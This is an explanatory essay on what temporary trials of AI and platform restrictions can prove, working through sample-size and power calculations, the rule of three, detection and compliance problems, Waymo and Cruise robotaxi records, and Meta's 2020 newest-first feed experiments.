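# Can temporary pilot trials of a deployment restriction settle a contested safety question?

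## What a trial of a restriction measures, and what it would mean to settle the question

Governments and companies sometimes limit an AI system or an online service for a few weeks or months, partly to find out whether the limit makes people safer. Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, and in any eight weeks about 1 user in 10,000 takes a dangerous overdose. A regulator believes the chatbot's answers about doses cause half of these overdoses and wants the company to switch those answers off. The company believes users would ask another chatbot instead, so the limit would prevent no overdoses. They agree to switch the answers off for eight weeks as a trial.

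A restriction is a limit on who may use a system, or on where, when or with which features they may use it. Withdrawing the system entirely also counts. In a pilot, or trial, someone imposes or lifts a restriction for a limited time, with the aim or the effect of producing evidence. This definition includes episodes that nobody planned as experiments, because people draw lessons from those too.

A trial can lift a restriction or impose one. Regulators lift a limit when they let robotaxis drive without a human safety driver, and OpenAI lifted one in steps when it released its language model GPT-2 during 2019. A biology laboratory trial can give a language model to some volunteers and withhold it from others. Examples of imposing a limit are the 2020 experiments that removed algorithmic ranking from Facebook and Instagram feeds, Britain's 2026 trials of social media limits for teenagers, limits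 on teenagers' use of AI chatbots, Italy's four-week block of ChatGPT in 2023, and the 18-day suspension in 2026 of Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5.

A short trial can mislead in different ways depending on whether it imposes a limit or lifts one. Someone who has used the medicine chatbot for a year and then loses the dose answers still remembers what it told them, and can put off a new question until the eight weeks are over. A short trial of the limit can therefore miss benefits that a permanent one would bring. When a trial lifts the limit instead, someone who gets the answers for the first time has no habits yet and may need months to find the dangerous uses, so the trial can miss harms.

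Either way, the trial needs a comparison group: similar people, places or periods without the restriction, used to estimate what would have happened anyway. If overdoses fall from 60 to 40 during the eight weeks, the restriction may have caused the drop, or the flu season may have ended. The users' own record from before the trial is a weak substitute. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a framework for trials that randomly give or withhold access to AI, warns that people use "baseline" for both a comparison group and a measurement taken beforehand, although the earlier measurement does not support a causal conclusion the way a randomised comparison group does.

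Randomisation means assigning the restriction by chance, so that the groups differ systematically only in the restriction. If the company let users choose, the cautious ones might switch the dose answers off and then have few overdoses because they were cautious. When nobody can randomise, as when a whole country blocks a service, analysts often use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the restricted group over the same period. If overdoses fall by 30 per million people in the blocked country and by 10 per million in a neighbouring one, the estimated reduction is 20 per million. This estimate assumes that overdose rates in the two countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

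### What "settle" can mean

The regulator and the company may both promise that the eight weeks will settle the matter but mean different things. In the narrowest sense, a trial settles the question if its estimate is precise enough to exclude one side's claim. A claim is excluded if it lies outside the confidence interval, the range of effect sizes that the data do not rule out at a stated level, usually 95%. An interval from 30% to 65% fewer overdoses excludes the company's claim of no effect, and one from 20% fewer to 10% more excludes the regulator's claim that the restriction halves overdoses. An interval from 65% fewer to 10% more excludes neither claim, even though someone could truthfully report "no significant effect" in a press release.

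Settling the question may also mean that the disputants end up agreeing. Classically, if two people know how likely each observation would be under each hypothesis, enough observations bring their beliefs together, however far apart they began. *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement Under Bayesian Learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) showed how much this result depends on their knowing those likelihoods. Suppose the company receives fewer reports of overdoses during the pilot. The regulator thinks such a fall is three times as likely if the limit works as if it does not, so each independent pilot with a fall multiplies the regulator's odds that the limit works by 3, and four multiply them by 81. The company thinks that users who leave for another chatbot also stop reporting to this one, so a fall is equally likely either way, and its odds stay the same however many pilots show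 one.

The two sides in that illustration hold fixed and opposite views of what a report means, but the theorem holds under much weaker conditions. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that vanishingly small uncertainty about how the observations arise can leave a substantial gap in beliefs even with unlimited data. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a textbook, works through their example with two possible states of the world, in which whenever one person finds the run of signals informative, he knows that the other finds it uninformative, and their final beliefs differ on every path the data could take. Many disputes do end when the data come in, but the result shows that more data won't necessarily resolve a dispute about what the data mean.

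The third meaning is practical: there is enough evidence to decide. Manski and Tetenov (2016), in *Sufficient trial size to inform clinical practice*, argued that the usual way of sizing medical trials is "at most loosely connected" to choosing treatments well. They proposed picking a sample large enough for near-optimal decisions, meaning decisions whose expected results fall only a little short of what full knowledge would allow. A related test appears in Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*: where the evidence supports only a range of values, ask whether the proposed action stays justified across the whole range. Say that losing the dose answers costs ordinary users enough that the limit is worth having only if it prevents at least a tenth of the overdoses. Then an interval from 15% to 70% is enough to decide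 on, and the two sides may go on arguing about the size of the effect for as long as they like. (They may also disagree about the tenth, and no count of overdoses will help them there.)

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a study of volunteers doing laboratory work with and without an AI system, argues that outcome measures should show how the system changes people's behaviour rather than feed a single yes-or-no test. Volunteers with AI received false details about the laboratory equipment and became badly confused, which a comparison of success rates alone would have hidden. For a restriction, this advice seems half right. The regulator could use a record of what users did when the dose answers disappeared to predict workarounds, and so judge how far to trust the headline number, but would still have to decide whether to keep the limit.

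### How many people a trial needs

Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. By convention, as the James Lind Library's *Recognition of the need for adequate numbers of observations in clinical trials* records, a reliable trial has a power of at least 80% and at most a 5% risk of reporting an effect where there is none. For those two values Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, offered an approximation short enough to memorise. For an outcome that either happens to a person or does not, it reads:

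n per group = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here d is the difference between the two groups' rates that the trial should detect, and p is the average of the two rates. The 16 comes from two conventions, a 5% two-sided test and 80% power. The test puts the threshold 1.96 standard errors from zero, and 80% power requires the true effect to lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond it. This gives 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or 15.7, which Lehr rounded up. Because d is squared, a trial needs four times as many people to detect half the difference.

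For overdoses, the comparison group's rate is 1 in 10,000, or 0.0001. If the regulator is right, the restricted group's rate is 0.00005. The average p is then 0.000075 and the difference d is 0.00005. This makes n 16 × 0.000075 / 0.0000000025, or about 480,000 people in each group and nearly a million in all. If the harm affected 1 person in 10, detecting a halving would take about 440 people per group by the same formula.

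The number of participants a trial needs depends on how many events it will record. The expected number of overdoses is 48 among 480,000 unrestricted users and 24 among 480,000 restricted ones. Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* offers a "Rule of 50", under which detecting the halving of a rare harm requires about 50 events in the control group. The same notes point out that a longer trial needs fewer participants because more of them suffer the harm while under observation. If overdoses occur at a steady rate, a trial of eighty weeks would need only about a tenth of the participants, an advantage a temporary pilot gives up by being short.

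Even the full-sized trial leaves much uncertain. With 48 overdoses against 24, the 95% interval runs from roughly 18% fewer to 69% fewer. That excludes "no effect" and puts the reduction above the regulator's 10% threshold, but the benefit could still be modest or large. If the company is right and each group has 48 overdoses, the interval runs from about 33% fewer to 50% more. That excludes the halving the regulator claimed, but not the 10% reduction that would justify the limit, so the trial would not settle the decision.

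A trial a tenth of the size might record 5 overdoses in the comparison group and 2 in the restricted group. The interval would stretch from over 90% fewer overdoses to about twice as many, which is compatible with nearly anything either side has said. Small trials also tend to overstate any effect they find, a problem that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes among its threats to validity. With 5 overdoses expected in the comparison group, the difference is statistically significant only if the restricted group happens to have almost none, and the trial then estimates that the restriction prevents nearly all overdoses when it actually prevents half.

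Under the same framework, new claims about AI should also meet a stricter standard, a false-alarm risk of 0.5% instead of 5%. At 80% power, this raises the 16 in Lehr's formula to about 27, and the overdose trial would need some 800,000 people per group. These figures are rough, and Lehr called his own formula crude, but no refinement would reduce half a million people to five thousand.

### When the pilot records no incidents

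Most pilots of a restriction are far smaller than this, and many will end with no incident, which does not by itself establish safety. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) made this point in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who were reporting no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. They reminded the surgeons of what is now called the rule of three. If no event occurs among n people, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n, provided n is above 30.

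If each person has a chance r of suffering the harm, the chance that none of n people does is about e^(−nr). That chance is 5% when e^(−nr) = 0.05, which gives nr = 2.996, so r is about 3/n.

Suppose the company tries the restriction on 3,000 users and sees no overdoses. The upper limit is then 1 in 1,000, ten times the rate that worried the regulator. Even without the restriction, 3,000 users would have about a 74% chance of getting through the eight weeks without an overdose. To lower the upper limit to 1 in 10,000, the company would need to see no overdoses among 30,000 users. The rule gives only an upper limit, which can be far above the true rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety practice, notes that regulators' guidance calls for the rule, but that the rule can overstate the frequency of a side effect nobody has observed.

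All of this assumes that somebody would have noticed an overdose. *Missing data as data* uses the example of burglaries: if 99% of a city's residents report that they had none, burglary is at least rare, but if only 10% report this and the rest are not heard from, it could be much more common. A trial's detection rate is the share of real incidents that its monitoring would notice. At a detection rate of 10%, the upper limit after a clean record is 30/n, so the 30,000 users establish a limit of only 1 in 1,000, rather than 1 in 10,000. Loke, Price and Herxheimer (2007), in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, found that active monitoring and checklists turn up substantially more side effects than waiting for patients to complain. We would expect a pilot with weak monitoring to record few incidents whether or not the restriction works.

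### When people do not comply

The discussion so far has assumed that every restricted user loses the dose answers and goes without. In practice, some will find a workaround, meaning any way to keep doing what the restriction aims to stop, such as using a second device, a friend's account or another service. The trial directly measures the effect of assignment, which is the difference in outcomes between users assigned to the restriction and those not, whether or not they complied. Statisticians call this the intention-to-treat effect.

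Suppose half of the restricted users comply, and the limit halves the risk for them but changes nothing for the rest. The restricted group's rate then falls from 10 overdoses per 100,000 people to 7.5, rather than to 5 as it would with full compliance. The effect of assignment is half as large, and because d is squared in the formula, the sample needed quadruples to about 1.9 million people per group. (The full formula gives 2.2 million, because the average rate p also rises a little.) The economist David McKenzie explains in the World Bank's *Power Calculations 101* that the sample needed grows with the inverse square of the difference in take-up between the groups, so 25% compliance requires 16 times the sample that full compliance does, and 10% requires 100 times.

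The rule assumes that compliance is unrelated to who stands to benefit. McKenzie examines that assumption in the World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited*. Let c be the share who comply, μ the average effect if everybody did, σ the standard deviation of the effect across people, and ρ the correlation between a person's effect and their complying. The expected effect of assignment is then cμ + ρσ√(c(1 − c)). In a job training programme, ρ may well be positive because people who expect to gain sign up, and the loss of power is then milder than the inverse square suggests. With a restriction on misuse, ρ may be negative, because the people most determined to get a dangerous answer are the most likely to look for it elsewhere. If 90% of users comply and all the preventable overdoses occur among the other 10%, the second term cancels the first, and assignment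 has no effect for a trial of any size to detect.

An analyst can estimate the effect among compliers by dividing the effect of assignment by the share who complied, so a 25% reduction at 50% compliance becomes a 50% reduction among compliers. This assumes that the order had no effect on people who ignored it, which is false if they moved to a worse chatbot. A legislator wants the effect of assignment, since people will also evade a law, while a scientist studying whether chatbot answers about doses cause overdoses wants the effect among compliers.

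Unlike a workaround, which stays within the restricted group, a spillover carries effects from one group to the other. A restricted user might ask an unrestricted flatmate to look up a dose, and the flatmate reads the answer too. Or restricted users might start telling their friends to ask a pharmacist, and overdoses fall in both groups. The comparison group then no longer shows what would have happened without the restriction. *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials*, which discusses patients who get the other group's treatment, notes that uneven mixing can shrink or exaggerate the estimate, and that a larger sample alone does not fix this.

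### Four kinds of validity, and what hidden behaviour does to them

The methodologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell sorted the ways a study can mislead into four kinds, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* applies the division to AI. Guarding well against one kind does not make up for guarding poorly against another. All four are harder to avoid in disputes over restrictions, because the behaviour at issue is often private and people sometimes conceal it on purpose.

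**Construct validity** concerns whether the trial measured the thing in dispute. Overdoses are rare and slow to count, so the company might instead count questions about doses as a proxy outcome, a measurable stand-in for the harm. With the dose answers switched off, users soon stop asking this chatbot about doses, so the count falls whether or not anyone is safer. In the framework's terms, a sound causal estimate of a badly chosen outcome is "a credible answer to the wrong question". When the harm is hidden, a trial may have only proxies to measure, and the restriction can break the link between proxy and harm that made the proxy useful.

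**Internal validity** concerns whether the restriction caused the difference between the groups. If the company updates the model for one group in the third week, the update may have caused the difference instead. Hidden behaviour can also distort the comparison. Suppose the company counts the overdoses that appear in its own chat logs. The recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the detection rate. Randomisation makes the groups alike at the start, but it does not keep their detection rates equal once the restriction gives one group a reason to take their questions elsewhere. If recorded overdoses halve, the true number may have halved with detection unchanged, or stayed the same while detection halved.

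Mukundan and colleagues describe this problem in general terms, using the example of epidemic case counts, which depend on both the number of infections and the share detected. When two explanations predict the same records, collecting more of those records cannot distinguish between them. A different kind of measurement can, such as hospital admissions for both groups, and so can a defensible assumption about how much detection could have changed. If detection in the restricted group fell by between zero and a half, the recorded halving is consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from a half to zero. Some of those reductions are below the regulator's threshold of a tenth, so the action is not justified at every value in that range.

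**External validity** is whether the result holds for other people, places and times. Loke and colleagues note that many medical trials exclude the patients most likely to be harmed. A trial of a restriction can unintentionally exclude the users most likely to cause harm, because people who plan to misuse a system rarely volunteer to have their use recorded. Users can also wait out an eight-week pilot, whereas over two years they learn workarounds and other companies have time to build a substitute. The pilot might therefore make a permanent limit look better or worse than it is, and its own data will not show which.

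**Statistical validity** concerns whether the data can support the conclusion, and a trial of 3,000 people with no overdoses fails on this ground alone. Imperfect detection increases the sample needed. If monitoring catches one overdose in ten in both groups, the recorded rates and the difference between them shrink tenfold, and the required sample grows tenfold, from 480,000 to 4.8 million per group. If the compliance rate is also one half, the required sample exceeds 19 million per group.

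## Robotaxis with and without a human safety driver

A trial of robotaxis should miss few of the incidents it needs to count. A crash on a public street is harder to hide than a question to a chatbot because it leaves damage, witnesses and often a police report. A 2021 federal order also requires robotaxi companies to report their crashes, including many minor ones, to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

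The restriction is a rule that a trained human must sit behind the wheel, ready to take over. California lifts it in stages, through two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether and where a company's cars may drive. It issues separate permits for testing with a human driver, testing without one, and deployment, which covers service to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers, and reviews its plan for keeping them safe. According to a 2026 California State Assembly committee paper, 36 companies hold the permit to test with a driver, six have received one to test without a driver, and three have received one for driverless deployment.

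The two agencies' decisions can come months apart. On 21 November 2025, the DMV approved a larger driving area for Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo then asked the CPUC to accept a revised passenger safety plan, and CPUC staff ruled on the request on 14 August 2026 (CPUC, 2026).

Each stage can supply evidence for the next, but some evidence is missing while a safety driver is on board, because when the driver brakes in time, nobody sees whether the car would have crashed. Companies use simulation to estimate what would have happened. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covers 6.1 million miles with trained operators, includes simulated collisions. These depend on the company's model of what everyone on the road would have done next. Driving without the safety driver removes that dependence, but the car's mistakes can then hurt people.

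An early study, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024), compared crash rates in San Francisco for human Uber drivers, robotaxis with a safety driver, and the driverless cars of Waymo and its rival Cruise. Robotaxis with a safety driver crashed about as often per mile as human drivers, and Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often than Waymo's. The study had only about 1 million driverless miles from Waymo and 750,000 from Cruise. The comparison also cannot isolate what the safety driver contributes, because companies remove the driver from cars they consider ready rather than at random.

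### The suspension of Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, braked and stopped. It then started to pull over with her underneath, and travelled another 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour, according to The Drive's account of the DMV's letter.

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, met the California DMV the next day. The DMV wrote in its suspension order that the video it saw ended at the first stop, and that Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the second movement from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. A Cruise spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) that the company had shown the complete video several times at the meeting. The California Highway Patrol backed the DMV's account.

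On 24 October the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits, effective immediately and with "no set time" for the suspension to end, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). The DMV argued that the attempt to pull over suggested Cruise's cars might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved, and that Cruise's omission had hindered its ability to evaluate the cars. Cruise stopped its robotaxi operations across the United States, and the Assembly paper of 2026 lists both permits as lost. In the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), San Francisco argued that the CPUC should also reverse its approval of unlimited robotaxi expansion, because the city had wanted safety requirements first.

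Everyone agreed that a crash had happened, but they disputed what the car did in the seconds afterwards, and the best record of that was Cruise's own video. Companies must report crashes by law, which lets regulators count them, but regulators still depend on the company for much of the detail. After October 2023, the DMV no longer trusted Cruise to provide it.

### How many miles it takes

Deaths are too rare for the DMV to have judged Cruise by them. In 2013 Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, and at that rate 10 million miles would produce about a tenth of a death. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

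Let F be the human drivers' chance of a death in any one mile, or 0.0000000109. The chance of completing one mile without a death is then R = 1 − F. If every mile carries the same independent risk, the chance of completing n miles without a death is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. Once this chance has fallen to 5%, a fleet with the human death rate would be unlikely to have a clean record, and a clean record lets us reject that death rate, or any higher one, with 95% confidence. The distance needed therefore satisfies:

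Rⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(R)

The top of the fraction is −2.996. Because F is tiny, ln(R) is almost exactly −F, or −0.0000000109. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 275 million miles, which is the rule of three applied to miles instead of people. Kalra and Paddock estimated that 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

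A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 5% chance of passing this test, which requires none. A fleet with half the human death rate would pass 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of it would pass 74% of the time. If one person dies, the distance needed to show the same thing rises to about 435 million miles.

To show that robotaxis are modestly safer than humans takes far more driving, because the death count must fall short of the human figure by more than chance would explain. Kalra and Paddock used this formula:

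n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

Here λ₀ is the death rate per mile for human drivers and λ₁ is the rate for robotaxis. The 0.842 again stands for 80% power, and 1.645 replaces 1.96 because this 5% test is one-sided. If robotaxis cause 20% fewer deaths, λ₁ is 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, and n is more than 11 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and robotaxis about 99. A count of 99 typically varies by about 10 either way through chance, so the gap of 25 is about two and a half times the chance variation, as the formula requires.

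The formula gives about 1.1 billion miles to show a halving of the death rate, and 215 billion to show a 5% improvement. More frequent harms need much less driving. Kalra and Paddock estimate that showing 20% fewer reported injuries would take 161 million miles. All of these figures are based on a known, fixed human rate, but the American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a real comparison would need even more miles.

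Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) said that, as a result, it might be impossible to gauge safety accurately until many driverless cars were on the road. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies and rules with scheduled reviews, so that regulators could learn as the cars spread.

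Those timescales assumed a fleet of 100 cars. Waymo now has thousands and drives about 4 million miles a week. At that rate, 275 million miles would take about sixteen months, but 11 billion would still take more than fifty years.

### What Waymo's record can decide

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in five metropolitan areas. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

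| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo reported the percentage reductions. We calculated the crash counts from those percentages and the number of crashes Waymo claims to have avoided, then calculated the intervals from the counts, treating the human rate as exact. Accounting for uncertainty in the human rate would widen the intervals somewhat, but not plausibly enough to bring any of them near zero.

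The estimates have also held steady as the miles accumulated. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of crash types between driverless and human-driven cars, summarises two peer-reviewed studies by Waymo's researchers. The first, from 2024, found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The second, from 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction for collisions between vehicles at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the second study also found an 85% reduction in serious injuries. Waymo's own updates put that reduction at 92% after 170 million miles and, in Waymo (2026), at 94% after 220 million.

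The data from these miles rule out the claim that Waymo's driverless cars injure people more often than human drivers do on the same city streets. They also limit how much a safety driver could help there. A perfect safety driver would have prevented all three serious-injury crashes, which is one per 90 million miles, or one per 31 million at the upper end of the interval. We don't need a comparison group of Waymo cars with safety drivers to establish this limit, because the driverless cars have so few serious crashes left to prevent.

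It is still unclear whether Waymo's robotaxis reduce deaths. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and acknowledges that it has too few miles to test deaths separately. Its 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure applies only if nobody died in any of the crashes, and it is based on a national death rate that includes freeways and motorcycles.

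Smaller subsets of the data are also inconclusive. In Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, and would have had none about 15% of the time. There were 9 head-on collisions in which an airbag deployed, against an expected 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even where the reduction is clear, its size varies by type of crash. It was 96% for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% for rear-end injury crashes.

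### Whether the comparison is fair

Waymo and its customers choose where the cars go, and any driver would crash less on quiet streets. Waymo therefore takes its human benchmark from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and weights each part of a city by its own mileage there. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the human mileage figures are annual averages. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the record is weak evidence of how safe the cars would be in a Chicago winter.

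The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a critic could reasonably ask how Waymo compares with a sober person in a new car. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study that addresses vehicle age. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest generation of cars, so newer vehicles explain very little of the gap. The comparison with sober drivers remains open because nobody has reliable local figures for how many miles people drive sober. Waymo replies that its cars replace the drivers who are on the road now, and comparing it with those drivers seems right for a regulator deciding whether to allow its cars.

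Human drivers report fewer of their crashes than robotaxi companies do. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, and Waymo raises the human rate for reported injuries to compensate. Critics may distrust this correction because it favours Waymo. Without it, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.6, and Waymo's reduction would shrink from 82% to about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, where unreported human crashes would make its cars look worse than they are.

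The most obvious objection, after Cruise, is that Waymo supplies the data. It publishes a list that lets outsiders match each crash to its federal report, and it takes the severity of the worst crashes from police records. If injury crashes had not really fallen, Waymo would have to be leaving out more than four in five of them, and the injured people, their insurers and the police would all have reason to notice. The mileage is harder for outsiders to check, but Waymo would have to be overstating it more than fivefold to account for the fall. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids using mileage by comparing the mix of crash types. Its results agree in direction with those of the mileage-based studies, but this method cannot show that there are fewer crashes.

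Waymo also changes its software as it accumulates miles, so its total pools many versions. About a third of those miles date from the first half of 2026. Suppose a new release doubled the rate of airbag crashes. In its first 10 million miles, or two and a half weeks of driving, it would have about six such crashes instead of three, which nobody could distinguish from bad luck. Waymo responds that it assesses each release before launch and uses the road record as a later check. That is sensible engineering, but it means confidence in next month's software depends mainly on the company's internal tests.

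Waymo also leaves places with little mileage out of the comparison. It excluded Atlanta and Mountain View for this reason, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025), and now covers five of the 15 areas where it offers rides. The omission is statistically sound, but it means the published record describes the cities where Waymo has the most experience.

Raw counts can mislead in the opposite direction. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company added vehicles, but the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that the crash rate per million miles was falling.

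### The freeway ban of November 2026

All of Waymo's comparisons leave out freeways, where it began carrying passengers in California only in November 2025. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, Waymo paused freeway service in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June to correct the problem, and returned to freeways in July. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) adds that the company's recall report described more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed work zones.

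On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. The ban applies to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). A DMV spokesperson told Kelety (*Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026) that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions, and suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

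The 95% reduction in serious crashes describes city streets, so it is consistent with the ban. Nobody crashed on Route 101, so a crash count would have recorded nothing there. The DMV relied instead on a proxy outcome, driverless cars entering places where people are working on the road. Such incursions are a plausible warning of future deaths, and waiting for enough deaths to measure would be indefensible. But an incursion without a collision may not appear in any crash report, so regulators cannot assume that they hear about as large a share of incursions as of injuries.

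The months from July to November were also, in effect, a trial of Waymo's fix. The new incidents show that the fix did not eliminate the problem, but to determine whether it made incursions rarer, we would need to know how many construction zones the cars passed safely before and after it. NHTSA faces a similar question about school buses. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the cars' illegal passes of stopped buses happened after Waymo said it had installed a remedy, and that investigators are examining whether the update failed.

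Waymo filed two further recalls on 19 November, one of them for closed freeway lanes, a problem it had not finished fixing. The ban was still in force in late November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The reported condition doesn't specify how many miles or construction zones would be enough. Waymo also has to gather this evidence without driverless testing on California's freeways, so it is continuing its freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. Whenever a specialist takes over near a construction zone, Waymo and the DMV will again have to infer what the car would have done alone.

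## Facebook and Instagram feeds without algorithmic ranking in 2020

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, can build a true comparison group by changing its software for some users and not others, whereas Waymo has to compare its cars with an estimate of what human drivers would have done. On both platforms an algorithm normally decides which posts a user sees first. Critics suspected that this ranking made Americans more hostile to their political opponents, and some wanted the platforms to go back to showing the newest posts first. In 2020 Meta and a team of outside academics tried newest-first feeds on thousands of users for three months around the US presidential election.

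Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues reported the results in *Science* in 2023, in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* According to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), the team recruited US adults through invitations at the top of their feeds. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen part of each group saw the newest posts first, while the rest kept their ranked feeds. The researchers surveyed participants up to five times and recorded their activity on the platform.

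Meta paid for the research and supplied the data. According to the team's press release, reproduced in Scimex's *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation*, the academics could choose the questions and had the final say over the papers, and Meta could reject a design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor and the project's independent observer, called the studies rigorous. Iyer also quotes his view that Meta "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

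### What changed and what did not

People with newest-first feeds spent about a fifth less time on the platforms than participants who kept the ranked feed. They spent 37% more time there than the average American user, while the ranked-feed group spent 73% more. (Iyer gives the reduction as 73%, apparently by mistaking the ranked-feed group's figure for the difference.) Some of that time went to competitors. Over the three months, people with newest-first feeds spent an extra 2.19 hours on TikTok and 5.63 hours on YouTube, increases of 36% and 20%. TikTok and YouTube also rank by algorithm, so the trial tested only the removal of Meta's ranking.

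The newest-first feeds also had different contents. These are the figures in the team's press release:

| Content | Average share of Facebook feeds | Change with newest-first feed | Average share of Instagram feeds | Change with newest-first feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | up 15.2% | 5.3% | up 4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | up 68.8% | 1.3% | up 22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | down 43% | 1.6% | no decrease |

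The changes are relative, so untrustworthy sources rose from 2.6% of the average Facebook feed to about 4.4%. The proposed remedy therefore exposed Facebook users to less uncivil content but more content from untrustworthy sources. Iyer notes that the changes in both kinds of content on Instagram were not statistically significant.

The researchers found that newest-first feeds led to no significant change in affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. They had expected the feeds to reduce it. They also found no significant change in political knowledge, reported turnout or polarisation over policy issues.

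In a blog post on the experiments, tecunningham (2023) puts the estimated effect on affective polarisation at less than 0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of about 0.03 either side. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread. Americans' affective polarisation rose by about 25 points on a 100-point scale over four decades, or 1.1 standard deviations, so 0.03 standard deviations is around 0.7 of a point. Even if the estimate were a reduction of the full 0.03, the data would exclude a reduction of more than about 1.4 points.

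That rules out the claim that turning off the ranking would quickly make people less polarised, but it is almost no evidence against a slower effect. Polarisation grew by 1.1 standard deviations over some forty years, or about 0.003 every six weeks, and participants had spent only six weeks in the trial, on average, when they answered the attitude questions. If Facebook's ranking had caused all of that growth, and switching it off merely stopped further growth, six weeks without it would have made a difference of 0.003, a tenth of what the trial could detect. By the inverse-square rule, the researchers would have needed about 100 times as many people to detect it, or 2.3 million on Facebook alone.

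Polarisation had been growing for twenty years before social media existed, and it grew most among Americans who used the internet least. These are better reasons to doubt that Facebook is the main cause than anything in the 2020 trial, and tecunningham does not believe that Facebook caused all of the polarisation.

Two other experiments ran over the same three months. In one, the team removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds, which cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. In the other, it reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Neither had a detectable effect on polarisation. Removing reshared posts did reduce people's knowledge of the news, by 0.07 standard deviations according to tecunningham, so these trials could detect an effect of that size on what people knew.

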